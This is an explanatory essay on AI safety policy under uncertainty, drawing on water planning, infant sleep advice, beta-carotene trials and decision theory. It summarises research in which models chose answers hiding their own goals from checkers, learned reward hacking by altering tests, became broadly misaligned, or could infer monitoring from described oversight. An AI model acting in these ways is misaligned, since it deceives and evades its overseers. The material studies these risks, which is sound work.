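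Most of the failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well. The agency therefore didn't need everyone to accept one climate forecast, and it won support for its eventual plan even from residents who doubted climate change.

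The team then compared the plan with six alternatives, including these:

| Plan | Futures with excessive costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan | nearly 120 |
| The 2005 plan with a review every five years | about 30 |
| The reviewed plan with more recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |
| The 2005 plan with every proposed improvement made at once | almost none |

The agency chose the third plan. Making every improvement at once would have been harder, and the managers thought the third plan struck a good balance. This was a rough judgment, because the team lacked good cost data and could only rank the plans by how difficult they would be to carry out. The regular review removed about 90 failures, while the extra recycling and storage removed only about five more. The figures come from a model. They are good evidence that the new plan copes better with dry conditions than the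 old one, but not that the region will have enough water.

### Fixing the triggers in advance

The review worked because the agency decided beforehand that every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand, and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set amount. This approach is called *adaptive planning*. Decision-makers choose their first steps, the signs they will watch, and the level of each sign, called a *trigger*, at which they will change course. If they wait to set the trigger, anyone who would lose from the change can argue that the evidence is not yet strong enough.

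Triggers can end a policy as well as strengthen it. David Robalino and Robert Lempert designed a clean energy subsidy that would stop once the technology reached a set market share, or if it was still doing badly after a set number of years. An AI rule with such a trigger would avoid the weakness that Kolt and colleagues found in the EU's AI Act, which allows revision but doesn't specify what should prompt it.

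Adaptive planning is much less useful if the harm comes before the warning. Water shortages build up over years, so a review every five years is often enough, but a fault in a widely used AI system might spread within hours. Triggers are also hard to set. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms destroy a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Someone also has to pay for the monitoring every year.

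Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers in their safety policies. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stricter safeguards. Mengesha approves of these triggers but objects that each covers a single category of danger and only what happens inside one company. No company has a clear trigger, for example, for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself. Anthropic has also proposed that a company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability level without them, an adaptive rule that weakens protection when the danger has grown.

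### Applications to AI

Several researchers recommend this style of policymaking for AI. Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit systems with many interacting parts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI rules as provisional, giving regulators the authority to change them, and judging them by their effects on society as a whole rather than by whether companies followed procedures. Officials who take this advice still have to decide which signs to watch and how bad things must get before they act.

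Mengesha recommends robust decision-making by name, arguing that companies and governments will not agree on probabilities but could still tell one another how they would respond to a crisis. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and other infrastructure, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

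The argument for the registry rests partly on experiments in which people had to contribute money to prevent a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when nobody knew how much was needed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies may face a similar problem, since none of them knows how much safety is enough or what the others will do. Publishing their plans would reduce their uncertainty about each other, but not about how much safety is enough.

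Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and that the filings may give everyone false confidence. The registry is better thought of as preparation for robust decision-making than as an example of it. It would test plans against a library of written scenarios, much as planners did before they had computers to generate thousands of them. But it could provide a record of how each organisation expects to behave, which a simulation would need.

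Nobody seems to have published a completed study that runs rival policies for frontier AI (the most advanced systems) through a large set of simulated futures in this way. Mengesha's paper contains no simulation. The closest study is perhaps *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which simulates an organisation deciding how much authority to give an AI system whose advice could be reliable, noisy, improving or getting worse. The decision rule it tested gave the AI less authority as its behaviour deteriorated and more as the evidence about it improved. But that rule updates probabilities, which robust decision-making is meant to do without, and the study concerns one organisation's choices rather than public policy.

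The third list, the relationships, is the obstacle to using this method for AI policy. A water agency has some idea of how rainfall becomes groundwater, but no comparable model connects a licensing scheme or a reporting duty to the chance of an AI disaster. Analysts would have to invent one.

Lempert and colleagues reply that a model is meant to show what follows from each assumption, not to predict. This is a good reply when evidence limits the assumptions. Robalino and Lempert, for instance, used economic data and theory to keep the quantities in their climate model within plausible ranges. For AI, a safeguard's plausible effectiveness may range from 0% to 100%, and the main finding would then be that the safeguard is worth having if it works. It would be more informative to study a narrower question, such as how quickly a regulator must learn of a fault to stop it spreading through a known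 network of products.

### Hidden probabilities and arbitrary thresholds

Analysts who count futures give each one equal weight. In the example with 30 futures, the officials tried evenly spaced levels of effectiveness. Suppose a colleague who has seen many safeguards fail tries 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% instead. Her list covers the same range with the same number of values, but it makes the weaker measure look better than the safeguard. The result also changes if the officials accept a loss of 80 instead of 50.

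| Choice | Acceptable futures, equal intervals, limit 50 | Colleague's list, limit 50 | Equal intervals, limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Safeguard | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| Weaker measure | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The colleague's list has the same effect as a belief that the safeguard will probably do little, even though nobody in the example gave a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this as a general worry about robust decision-making and trace it to the earlier methods behind it. Operations researchers proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972 and said that it was equivalent to treating every state as equally likely, if the chooser cared only whether the result was acceptable. Another earlier method, Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, favours the option that is best under the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities, which treats each set as equally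 likely.

Practitioners reply that they use the futures mainly to find weaknesses, which answers much of the objection. Analysts will find that the safeguard fails when the danger is large and its effect is small, whether they run a few such futures or many. The objection is stronger when people use the count to choose a policy, as the California agency partly did.

Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities explicitly at the end of the analysis. Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of both across 1,611 futures. They then mapped which policy did best for each pair of probabilities a reader might assign to severe climate damage and to an economy that departs from standard theory. The combination did best when both probabilities were moderate or large, while a tax alone was better when they were small. Readers with different beliefs could each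 see which policy was best given those beliefs. Officials can similarly ask how likely a safeguard must be to work before it is worth its cost.

The threshold is arbitrary in a different way. The developers define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no account of how small the regret must be. The usual answer is that the people affected should decide, as the California agency did when it chose its 20% limit. This is reasonable because how much loss to accept is partly a question of values. But an official who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that favours her preferred policy. In the example, she could get the weaker measure adopted by raising the limit to 80. Officials should therefore set the limit before seeing the results, then check whether a slightly different one would change the outcome.

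Analysts also need a reason to use a threshold, since they could instead look for the policy that is best in the most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a comparison with approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If each future is treated as a voter, a policy that is acceptable in almost all futures scores well, even if it is not the best in any of them. The comparison helps explain the threshold's appeal, but the hidden probabilities remain, because an analyst who adds futures of one kind gives that kind more votes.

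There is little evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the policies it has produced are meant to last for decades, so nobody can yet compare their results with those of other approaches. Existing studies cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. Supporters can cite many failures of forecasting, but these equally support any other alternative to forecasting.

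### The mechanism nobody listed

A mechanism that nobody has thought of is missing from every run. If the analysts in the example had left out a way for AI to cause harm that the safeguard cannot affect, a million futures would not have revealed it. Worse, a large number of futures can make a study look more complete than it is.

The method's developers accept that nobody can list every relevant factor in advance, so they invite people with different views to suggest uncertainties, and they repeat the analysis as they learn more. They finish by having a computer search the whole range of the model for futures that would overturn the recommendation. This search guards against a careless choice of futures, but it covers only the quantities that someone put into the model. Outsiders who disagree with the analysts are more likely to find what is missing.

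Another defence is that a policy which does well in many known futures is also more likely to do well in ones nobody imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure they would endorse it. Whether it holds depends on why the policy does well. An emergency team that can shut down faulty systems, warn the public and restore services may be useful in a crisis that nobody foresaw. But a filter might pass a thousand simulated tests because it recognises each attack in them, and that success is no reason to expect it to stop a different attack.

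## How reliable is the judgement that a measure is harmless?

The break-even condition includes a guess at the chance that a measure will backfire. People tend to guess close to zero when the measure is cheap, it has a sensible rationale, and nobody can think of a way it could hurt. Two medical measures that fitted this description caused deaths.

### Putting infants to sleep on their fronts

From the mid-1950s until 1988, many childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The advice cost nothing to follow. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, but on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and might flatten one side of its head by always turning towards the middle of the room. His book sold about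 50 million copies, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*.

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 childcare texts and 40 studies of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. The review found no randomised trials. Almost all the studies compared babies who had died with living babies from the same community.

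Two studies published by 1970 suggested that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies. Together they give an odds ratio of 2.93, so the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were about three times as high among the babies who died as among the living ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 7.47, so the size of the effect was very uncertain, but chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Books kept recommending the front position for another 18 years.

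Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991. Rates of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) fell by 50% to 70% in numerous countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to use that position caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude, because it assumes that without the advice the death rate throughout that period would have been as low as it was just after the campaign. Still, there is little doubt that sleeping on the front raises the risk of SIDS. According to *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, studies that adjusted for other differences between families found odds ratios between 2.3 and 13.1 for babies put to sleep that way.

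Some doctors had warned early about babies sleeping on their fronts. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) cites a 1944 study in which 68% of the babies who died lay in that position. New York State responded with a campaign against it. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He rejected suffocation as the explanation, and the campaign did not last. Even if he was right about the blankets, he had ruled out only one way that sleeping on the front could be dangerous.

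Parents could also see a benefit from the position, because babies sleep longer on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues explain that this is probably because the position weakens the body's control of breathing and circulation and makes babies harder to rouse. The longer sleep that parents welcomed may therefore have been a sign of the danger.

No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams had collected data, and nobody combined the two early studies.

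The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS for other reasons, such as social and economic circumstances. Suppose sleeping on the front triples a baby's risk, but the families who choose it would otherwise have half the risk of other families. Researchers would observe a ratio of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If those families would otherwise have a third of the risk, the ratio would be 1 and front sleeping would look harmless. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. It reverses when the advice changes, because the families who ignore the new advice tend to be at higher risk. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later ones. The effect is probably not the whole explanation, because grieving parents may also have misreported how their babies slept, and researchers may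 have been less likely to publish results that contradicted the advice.

Evidence about AI safeguards could mislead people in the same way. The most careful companies will probably be the first to adopt a voluntary safeguard, and they would have fewer accidents even without it. If the safeguard does some harm, a regulator who compares the companies that use it with those that don't may see no difference, or even a benefit.

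### Beta-carotene for smokers

The case for giving smokers beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, rested on much better evidence. Beta-carotene is an antioxidant, so researchers had a plausible reason to think it protected cells from damage. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* counts nine major studies of lung cancer and carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene. In all nine, people who ate more carotenoids had less lung cancer. Most studies found an even stronger link with fruit and vegetables in general. In hindsight, this suggested that something else in the food, or in the lives of people who eat it, was responsible for the lower rates.

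Researchers tested the idea on 29,133 male smokers in Finland, aged 50 to 69. They randomly assigned each man to take beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo every day, and followed the men for five to eight years. As *The alpha-tocopherol, beta-carotene lung cancer prevention study* (1994) explains, the trial was double-blind, so neither the men nor the staff treating them knew who was taking what.

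*The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports that lung cancer was 18% more common among the men who took beta-carotene than among those who did not, with a confidence interval from 3% to 36%. The death rate was also 8% higher among the men who took it. Since 876 men developed lung cancer, the 18% means roughly 470 cases in the half of the trial that took beta-carotene and 400 in the half that did not, or about five extra cases per 1,000 men who took it. A doctor with a hundred such patients would have expected half an extra case, too few to notice.

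A second trial, CARET, gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, including smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* reports more lung cancer and more deaths from it among those who took the supplements, and calls the results "highly consistent" with the Finnish ones. The effects of the two substances can be separated in the Finnish trial but not in CARET, where everyone in the treated group took both.

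Beta-carotene may not harm everyone. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* describes a trial among 22,071 American doctors, only 11% of whom smoked. Those who took beta-carotene for about 13 years had slightly less lung cancer than the others, but with only 178 cases, the trial could not rule out an increase as large as the Finnish one. An expert who had seen only this trial could reasonably have called the supplement harmless and then recommended it to smokers, the people most likely to want protection from lung cancer.

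A long-term study had already linked low carotene intake to lung cancer in 1981, so the mistaken hope that carotene would prevent the disease lasted at least 13 years. The trial that ended this hope harmed some of the men in it, but without a trial researchers would have had only the observational studies, nearly all of which wrongly suggested a benefit. Few measures that look cheap and harmless will be tested on this scale, because the test would cost far more than it seems worth.

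### Remembered failures and base rates

People remember these two cases because they went wrong, while advice that proves harmless rarely gets a historical review. The two failures could have come from twenty measures judged harmless or from twenty thousand, so an official can't use them to estimate how likely the next such measure is to backfire. Gilbert and colleagues call it unusual for health advice to have so large an effect on mortality.

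Estimating how often these judgements are wrong would require a list of measures that experts had judged harmless in advance, with good evidence of what each one did. Even a long list with no failures would show only that backfires are fairly rare. The $1 million safety rule in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile when its chance of backfire exceeded 4%. If 4% of comparable measures backfired, the chance of finding no failures among *n* of them would be 0.96<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 74. AI policy is too new to have 74 comparable measures with known results.

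The cases are more useful for showing how a false judgement of harmlessness persists. In the first, an experiment disproved one mechanism of harm and people neglected the others. In the second, the evidence came from people who differed in many ways besides their diet. Both harms were also too rare for any one parent or doctor to detect. An official can check a proposed AI measure for each of these problems even if she does not know the base rate.

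### Can text about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

One AI measure, changing the descriptions of AI in the text used to train AI models, has gone from a plausible idea to a controlled experiment in about a year.

A large language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. This includes text about films in which computers turn on their crews and technical essays on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then teach to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in a stage called post-training.

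In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner argued that such text could make models misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. A model trained to predict essays about treacherous AI may learn that AIs behave treacherously, and then do so itself when a user addresses it as an AI. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment. He wanted labs to test the idea and, if the tests supported it, to remove some of the text from their training data or add more about well-behaved AI. He didn't ask pessimists to stop publishing, and doubted that their silence would matter among trillions of other words.

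Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the test. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- The *unfiltered* model read ordinary text from the internet.
- The *filtered* model read the same text with most discussion of AI removed.
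- Another model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well.
- A further model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of similar documents in which AI systems behaved badly.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from the people who check it. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The researchers produced synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 textbook questions, to test whether the effect spread beyond situations the models had read about.

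The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned answer to 45% of the main questions. Filtering lowered this to 31%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, but the rate on the held-out questions stayed at 40%.

That increase, from 45% to 51%, is weaker evidence than it looks. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model may only have moved from nearly guessing to guessing. Better evidence comes from models trained with the bad examples concentrated at the end of base training. They chose the misaligned answer to 74% of the main questions and 68% of the held-out ones, well above chance. Turner's mechanism therefore looks real, at least in small models that have not yet had post-training.

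### The reversal after further training

Hardly anyone uses a base model directly, so Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and asked the questions again. The percentages of misaligned answers, with no added instruction to behave well, were:

| Text about AI | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
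|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

The model trained on bad examples throughout went from the worst of the first four to the second best. It scored 27%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered one. By this measure, a lab would do better to add millions of documents about treacherous AI than to remove existing ones.

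Tice and colleagues offer a possible explanation from earlier research. A model that sees many examples of bad behaviour early in training may form a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can then suppress more precisely. Other researchers have similarly found that models pretrained on some toxic language can end up safer than models pretrained on none. If this is right, a filtered model is harder to correct because it has only a weak representation of the behaviour it is supposed to avoid.

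The explanation accounts for only some of the results in the table. When the researchers added the bad examples at the end of base training, the finished model was worse than the unfiltered one, at 46%. The model may have had too little time to learn them as one kind of behaviour among many, but nobody has shown this. The model trained on bad examples throughout also became better behaved partway through base training, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for these patterns. They trained each model only once, so luck may account for some of the differences.

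Tests of the base models alone would suggest that bad examples are harmful and that filtering is a good remedy. In the finished models, bad examples were harmful only if they came late, and filtering had a much smaller advantage, just four points over doing nothing. The good examples did best throughout, so adding them is the better-supported measure.

### The cost of filtering

The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It removed any document that mentioned certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The researchers wanted to catch every one of 230 sample documents in which AI or another non-human intelligence comes into conflict with people, so they accepted many false alarms. They removed, for example, a news report of a public meeting on military ethics, which mentions a robot that finds land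 mines, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on making friends at work. Tice and colleagues say that such a blunt method is probably unsuitable for commercial models.

Filtering did little damage to general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 49% across seven standard tests after post-training, and the filtered one 48%. Adding good examples lowered the average more, by two to four points depending on when in training they were added. Four points is a modest drop on average, but the model trained on good examples throughout lost 11 points on a test of simple science questions, from 85% to 74%, and 11 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Some of that may be luck too. Developers who added the examples only at the end would lose about two points on average and keep most of the benefit.

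None of the seven tests was designed to measure a model's understanding of AI, which is the knowledge a filter is most likely to remove. A model trained on almost nothing about deceptive AI may be poor at helping researchers prevent it and at advising officials on how dangerous AI might be. Partly for these reasons, Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend filtering. There is a hint of the problem in one personality test, where the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. They think its answers were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

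Filtering also adds little once good examples are in place. Adding it lowered the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 9% to 4%. After post-training, the rate was 16% for the model with both measures and 13% for the one with good examples alone. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 7% and 9% respectively. Tice and colleagues conclude that such small gains do not justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text.

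They make an exception for narrow filters, such as one that removes detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Those descriptions could help the model work out when someone is watching, and removing them would take away much less knowledge than removing every document that calls a robot dangerous.

### What the tests could miss

The main results for good examples are impressive, but they all come from questions with two answers, one of which is plainly wrong. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also means that a capable model can recognise the approved answer and give it regardless of how it would act in practice.

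A small model's answer shows which option it predicts an AI assistant would choose in a short written scenario, but a company deploying a model needs to know how that model will act over hours of work with access to email and computer code. Tice and colleagues could not test this because their models are too weak for such work, and they warn developers not to treat the method as enough to make a system safe.

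The synthetic documents also resembled the test. For each main question, the researchers produced about 2,800 documents on average in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, so the models could be expected to do well on these questions. The held-out questions are a better test, since the models had been trained on no matching documents and still improved from 40% to 6%. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers.

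Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction, including versions of old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply lessons from a gentle story to a high-stakes choice. They also say the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test questions. If so, the fall from 45% to 9% overstates how well the method would work in situations the documents don't cover.

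Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four main models became broadly misaligned, and none of the changes to the pretraining text protected them consistently. After training on the risky financial advice, even the model previously trained on good examples throughout recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

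The earlier improvement is still worthwhile despite this failure. But good examples may not protect a model through later training, and a developer who relies on them would get no warning from a low score on the main questions.

### Filtering because it is cheap

In 2026 an advocate on an AI safety forum argued that labs should filter out large amounts of text about dangerous AI and add millions of stories about AI systems that help and protect people. The advocate relied on the experiment by Tice and colleagues, and acknowledged that good examples worked better than filtering. The advocate also argued that changing the mixture of training text would be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the chance of catastrophe, because it needs no new kind of model and costs little compared with the rest of training.

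The advocate is right about the price. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens of synthetic text, and adding half that many tokens at the end of training reduced misaligned answers to 15% in the finished model. The argument for adding good examples is fairly strong, because the measured effect is large, persists after post-training and extends to the held-out questions, and the known drawback is a loss of a few points of ability. However, the advocate asks mainly for stories and other documents about kind AI systems, and stories were the type of text that did poorly in the experiment.

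The argument is much weaker for filtering, because it includes the cost of running the filter but not what the model loses. It also assumes that filtering cannot do harm. There is some reason to doubt this, because the finished model that had the most text about bad AI throughout its training did better than the one that had the least.

A filtered model could also go wrong during later training in a way these tests would not detect. Developers often train models by rewarding success at a task, and models sometimes learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a programming model might alter the tests that check its code. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models that learned to reward hack could become misaligned in other ways. After ordinary safety training,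 these models behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on their own. The problem disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general.

What a model learns from an action therefore seems to depend partly on what it has read about that action. This can be an argument for filtering, since a model that had never read about reward hacking might be slower to try it. But if it discovers the trick anyway, it will have less context for judging what the trick means and less reason to correct itself. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Developers who add text can at least choose the context they give the model, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. Anthropic has since said that one implication of its research on how models acquire a personality is to add positive examples of AI characters.

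The advocate's appeal to a slight reduction in catastrophic risk would justify almost any cheap change to training, including the opposite of the one proposed. Someone could cite the same experiment to argue that labs should add documents about treacherous AI early in training, because the finished model trained that way scored eight points better than the unfiltered one. Doing this based on one small model would be reckless, given how badly the late additions turned out. Filtering has better results before post-training, but its four-point advantage afterwards also comes from one small model and the same set of questions.

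A lab can investigate the matter by experiment. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so the lab could afford to repeat the comparison several times and measure how much the results vary by chance. It should also test larger models, since earlier research suggests that the influence of pretraining grows with model size. And it should compare the models after post-training, on tasks that resemble their intended work, because the safest base model may not become the safest finished model.

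## Can a package be justified when its parts are not?

Advocates often propose AI safeguards in bundles. Casper and colleagues, for example, recommend fifteen process rules. A government might have good reason to adopt several measures together even if it finds that none is worth adopting alone. This depends on how the measures combine and which decision rule the government uses.

### Buying both measures

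In the earlier example with two mechanisms, a disaster costs 100, and each measure costs 10 and stops one mechanism. When the government could adopt only one measure, both maximin and minimax regret favoured doing nothing. If it can adopt both, it spends 20 and loses nothing more, whichever mechanism is at work.

| Choice | No danger | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
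| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Measure 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Measure 2 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| Both measures | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both rules now favour the pair by a wide margin. So does the Hurwicz rule, unless the government's coefficient of optimism is above 0.8.

Each measure is a poor choice alone because it does nothing about the other mechanism, but together they cover both. The first measure the government buys raises its worst loss from 100 to 110, and the second lowers it to 20. Under maximin, which ranks options by their worst loss, protection has no value until it covers every mechanism.

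For the same reason, the result can change if there is a third mechanism that neither measure stops. The pair then loses 120 at worst, and doing nothing is again the maximin choice. The pair is still the minimax-regret choice if nobody knows how to stop the third mechanism, because the government would regret only the 20 it spent. If a third measure could have stopped it for another 10, the pair's largest regret rises to 110, and the government should buy all three.

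### Hedging under ambiguity

Investors hedge when they buy two assets that do well in opposite conditions. *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging* (2017) explains that when probabilities are unknown, hedging reduces uncertainty by mixing different options' results in each state. The uncertainty aversion axiom behind maxmin expected utility expresses this idea by stating that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

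The earlier policy of dividing the companies between the two measures, which lost 60 at worst, is a mixture in this sense, with half of measure 1 and half of measure 2. In a package, the government instead adds the measures together and pays for both in full. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, get from mixing to adding in a few steps. *V*(*a*) is the value the chooser places on a set of gains and losses *a*.

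1. If *a* and *b* are equally good, the axiom implies that half of each is worth at least ½*V*(*a*) + ½*V*(*b*).
2. If *b* is worse than *a*, add a fixed sum to *b* in every state until they are equally good. A fixed sum cannot hedge anything, so it raises the value of *b*, or of any mixture, by exactly its own amount. The inequality therefore still holds once the sum is taken away again.
3. Doubling all the gains and losses doubles their value, so *V*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *V*(*a*) + *V*(*b*).

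Suppose everyone knows that a disaster is coming but not which of two mechanisms will cause it. Compared with doing nothing, measure 1 gains 90 under mechanism 1 and loses 10 under mechanism 2. Measure 2 does the reverse. Judged separately by its worst case, each measure is worth −10, for a total of −20, but adopting both gains 80 under either mechanism.

The chooser judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. She assumes mechanism 2 is at work when she judges measure 1, and mechanism 1 when she judges measure 2, but these assumptions can't both be right. When she judges the pair together, she has to use the same probabilities for both measures, and no probabilities are bad for both.

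The earlier case, in which the chance of disaster is 40% but nobody can divide it between the mechanisms, is less extreme. Maxmin expected utility rules out either measure alone, because the expected loss could be as high as 50, compared with 40 for doing nothing. It favors adopting both, which has an expected loss of only 20.

This hedge stops being worthwhile if there are too many mechanisms to cover, or if too much of the danger comes from mechanisms the government hasn't identified. With five mechanisms and a separate measure for each, the full package would cost 50, more than the expected loss of 40 from doing nothing. If as much as 15 of the 40 percentage points might belong to an unidentified mechanism, the pair has an expected loss of up to 35, including its cost, and is still worth buying. If it might be 25 points, the figure rises to 45 and the government should do nothing. An advocate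 who defends a package as a hedge therefore has to argue that it covers most of the danger.

### Elga's two bets

The hedge also depends on the government considering both measures together. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a similar problem to argue against imprecise probabilities. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Many philosophers would say that such evidence doesn't support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10% to 80%.

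Take someone who has that range for the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Elga offers her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she wins $5 whatever the weather. She knows that both bets are coming, her opinion about rain won't change between them, and she cares only about money.

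If she had an exact probability of rain, *x*, bet A would be worth 15 − 25*x* dollars on average and bet B would be worth 25*x* − 10. Bet A has a positive expected value when *x* is below 60%, and bet B does when *x* is above 40%, so she would take at least one bet whatever *x* was. With a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A could be as low as −$5 and that of bet B as low as −$7.50. Many of the rules that theorists have proposed for imprecise probabilities allow her to refuse bet A and then bet B. She would then end up with nothing, when taking both bets would have given her $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

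Elga considers and rejects several ways to stop the bettor from refusing both bets. She could bet as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact probability is also too thin to support exact betting odds. She could instead narrow her range after each choice, so that refusing bet A makes her more confident of rain. Elga replies that refusing a bet is no more evidence of rain than choosing to wear a rain poncho is.

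She could also adopt a rule that she must take bet B if she refuses bet A, either because she planned to or because refusing both is an irrational sequence. Elga objects that once she has refused bet A, it has no further effect on her. Bet B offers her the same money as it would if nobody had ever mentioned bet A, so she can't be rationally required to take it in one case and free to refuse it in the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities, though he allows that two of them might reasonably have different ones.

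The two safety measures have the same structure when the chance of disaster is 40% but its division between the two mechanisms is unknown. Any division gives one mechanism at least 20 of the 40 points, twice what makes its measure worth adopting, so an official with exact probabilities adopts at least one measure. An official who follows maxmin expected utility and considers each measure in isolation adopts neither. She accepts an expected loss of 40, when adopting both would have limited it to 20 under every division.

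### Looking ahead to the second choice

Several philosophers have replied that a sensible person would take the second bet into account before answering the first. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the reasoning for someone who follows maxmin expected utility. Her lowest expected gains, in dollars, are:

| First decision | Then take bet B | Then refuse bet B |
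|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | 5 | −5 |
| Refuse bet A | −7.50 | 0 |

If she has taken bet A, she will take bet B as well, because 5 is better than −5. If she has refused bet A, she will refuse bet B. She can work this out beforehand, so her first decision is really between winning $5 and winning nothing, and she takes both bets.

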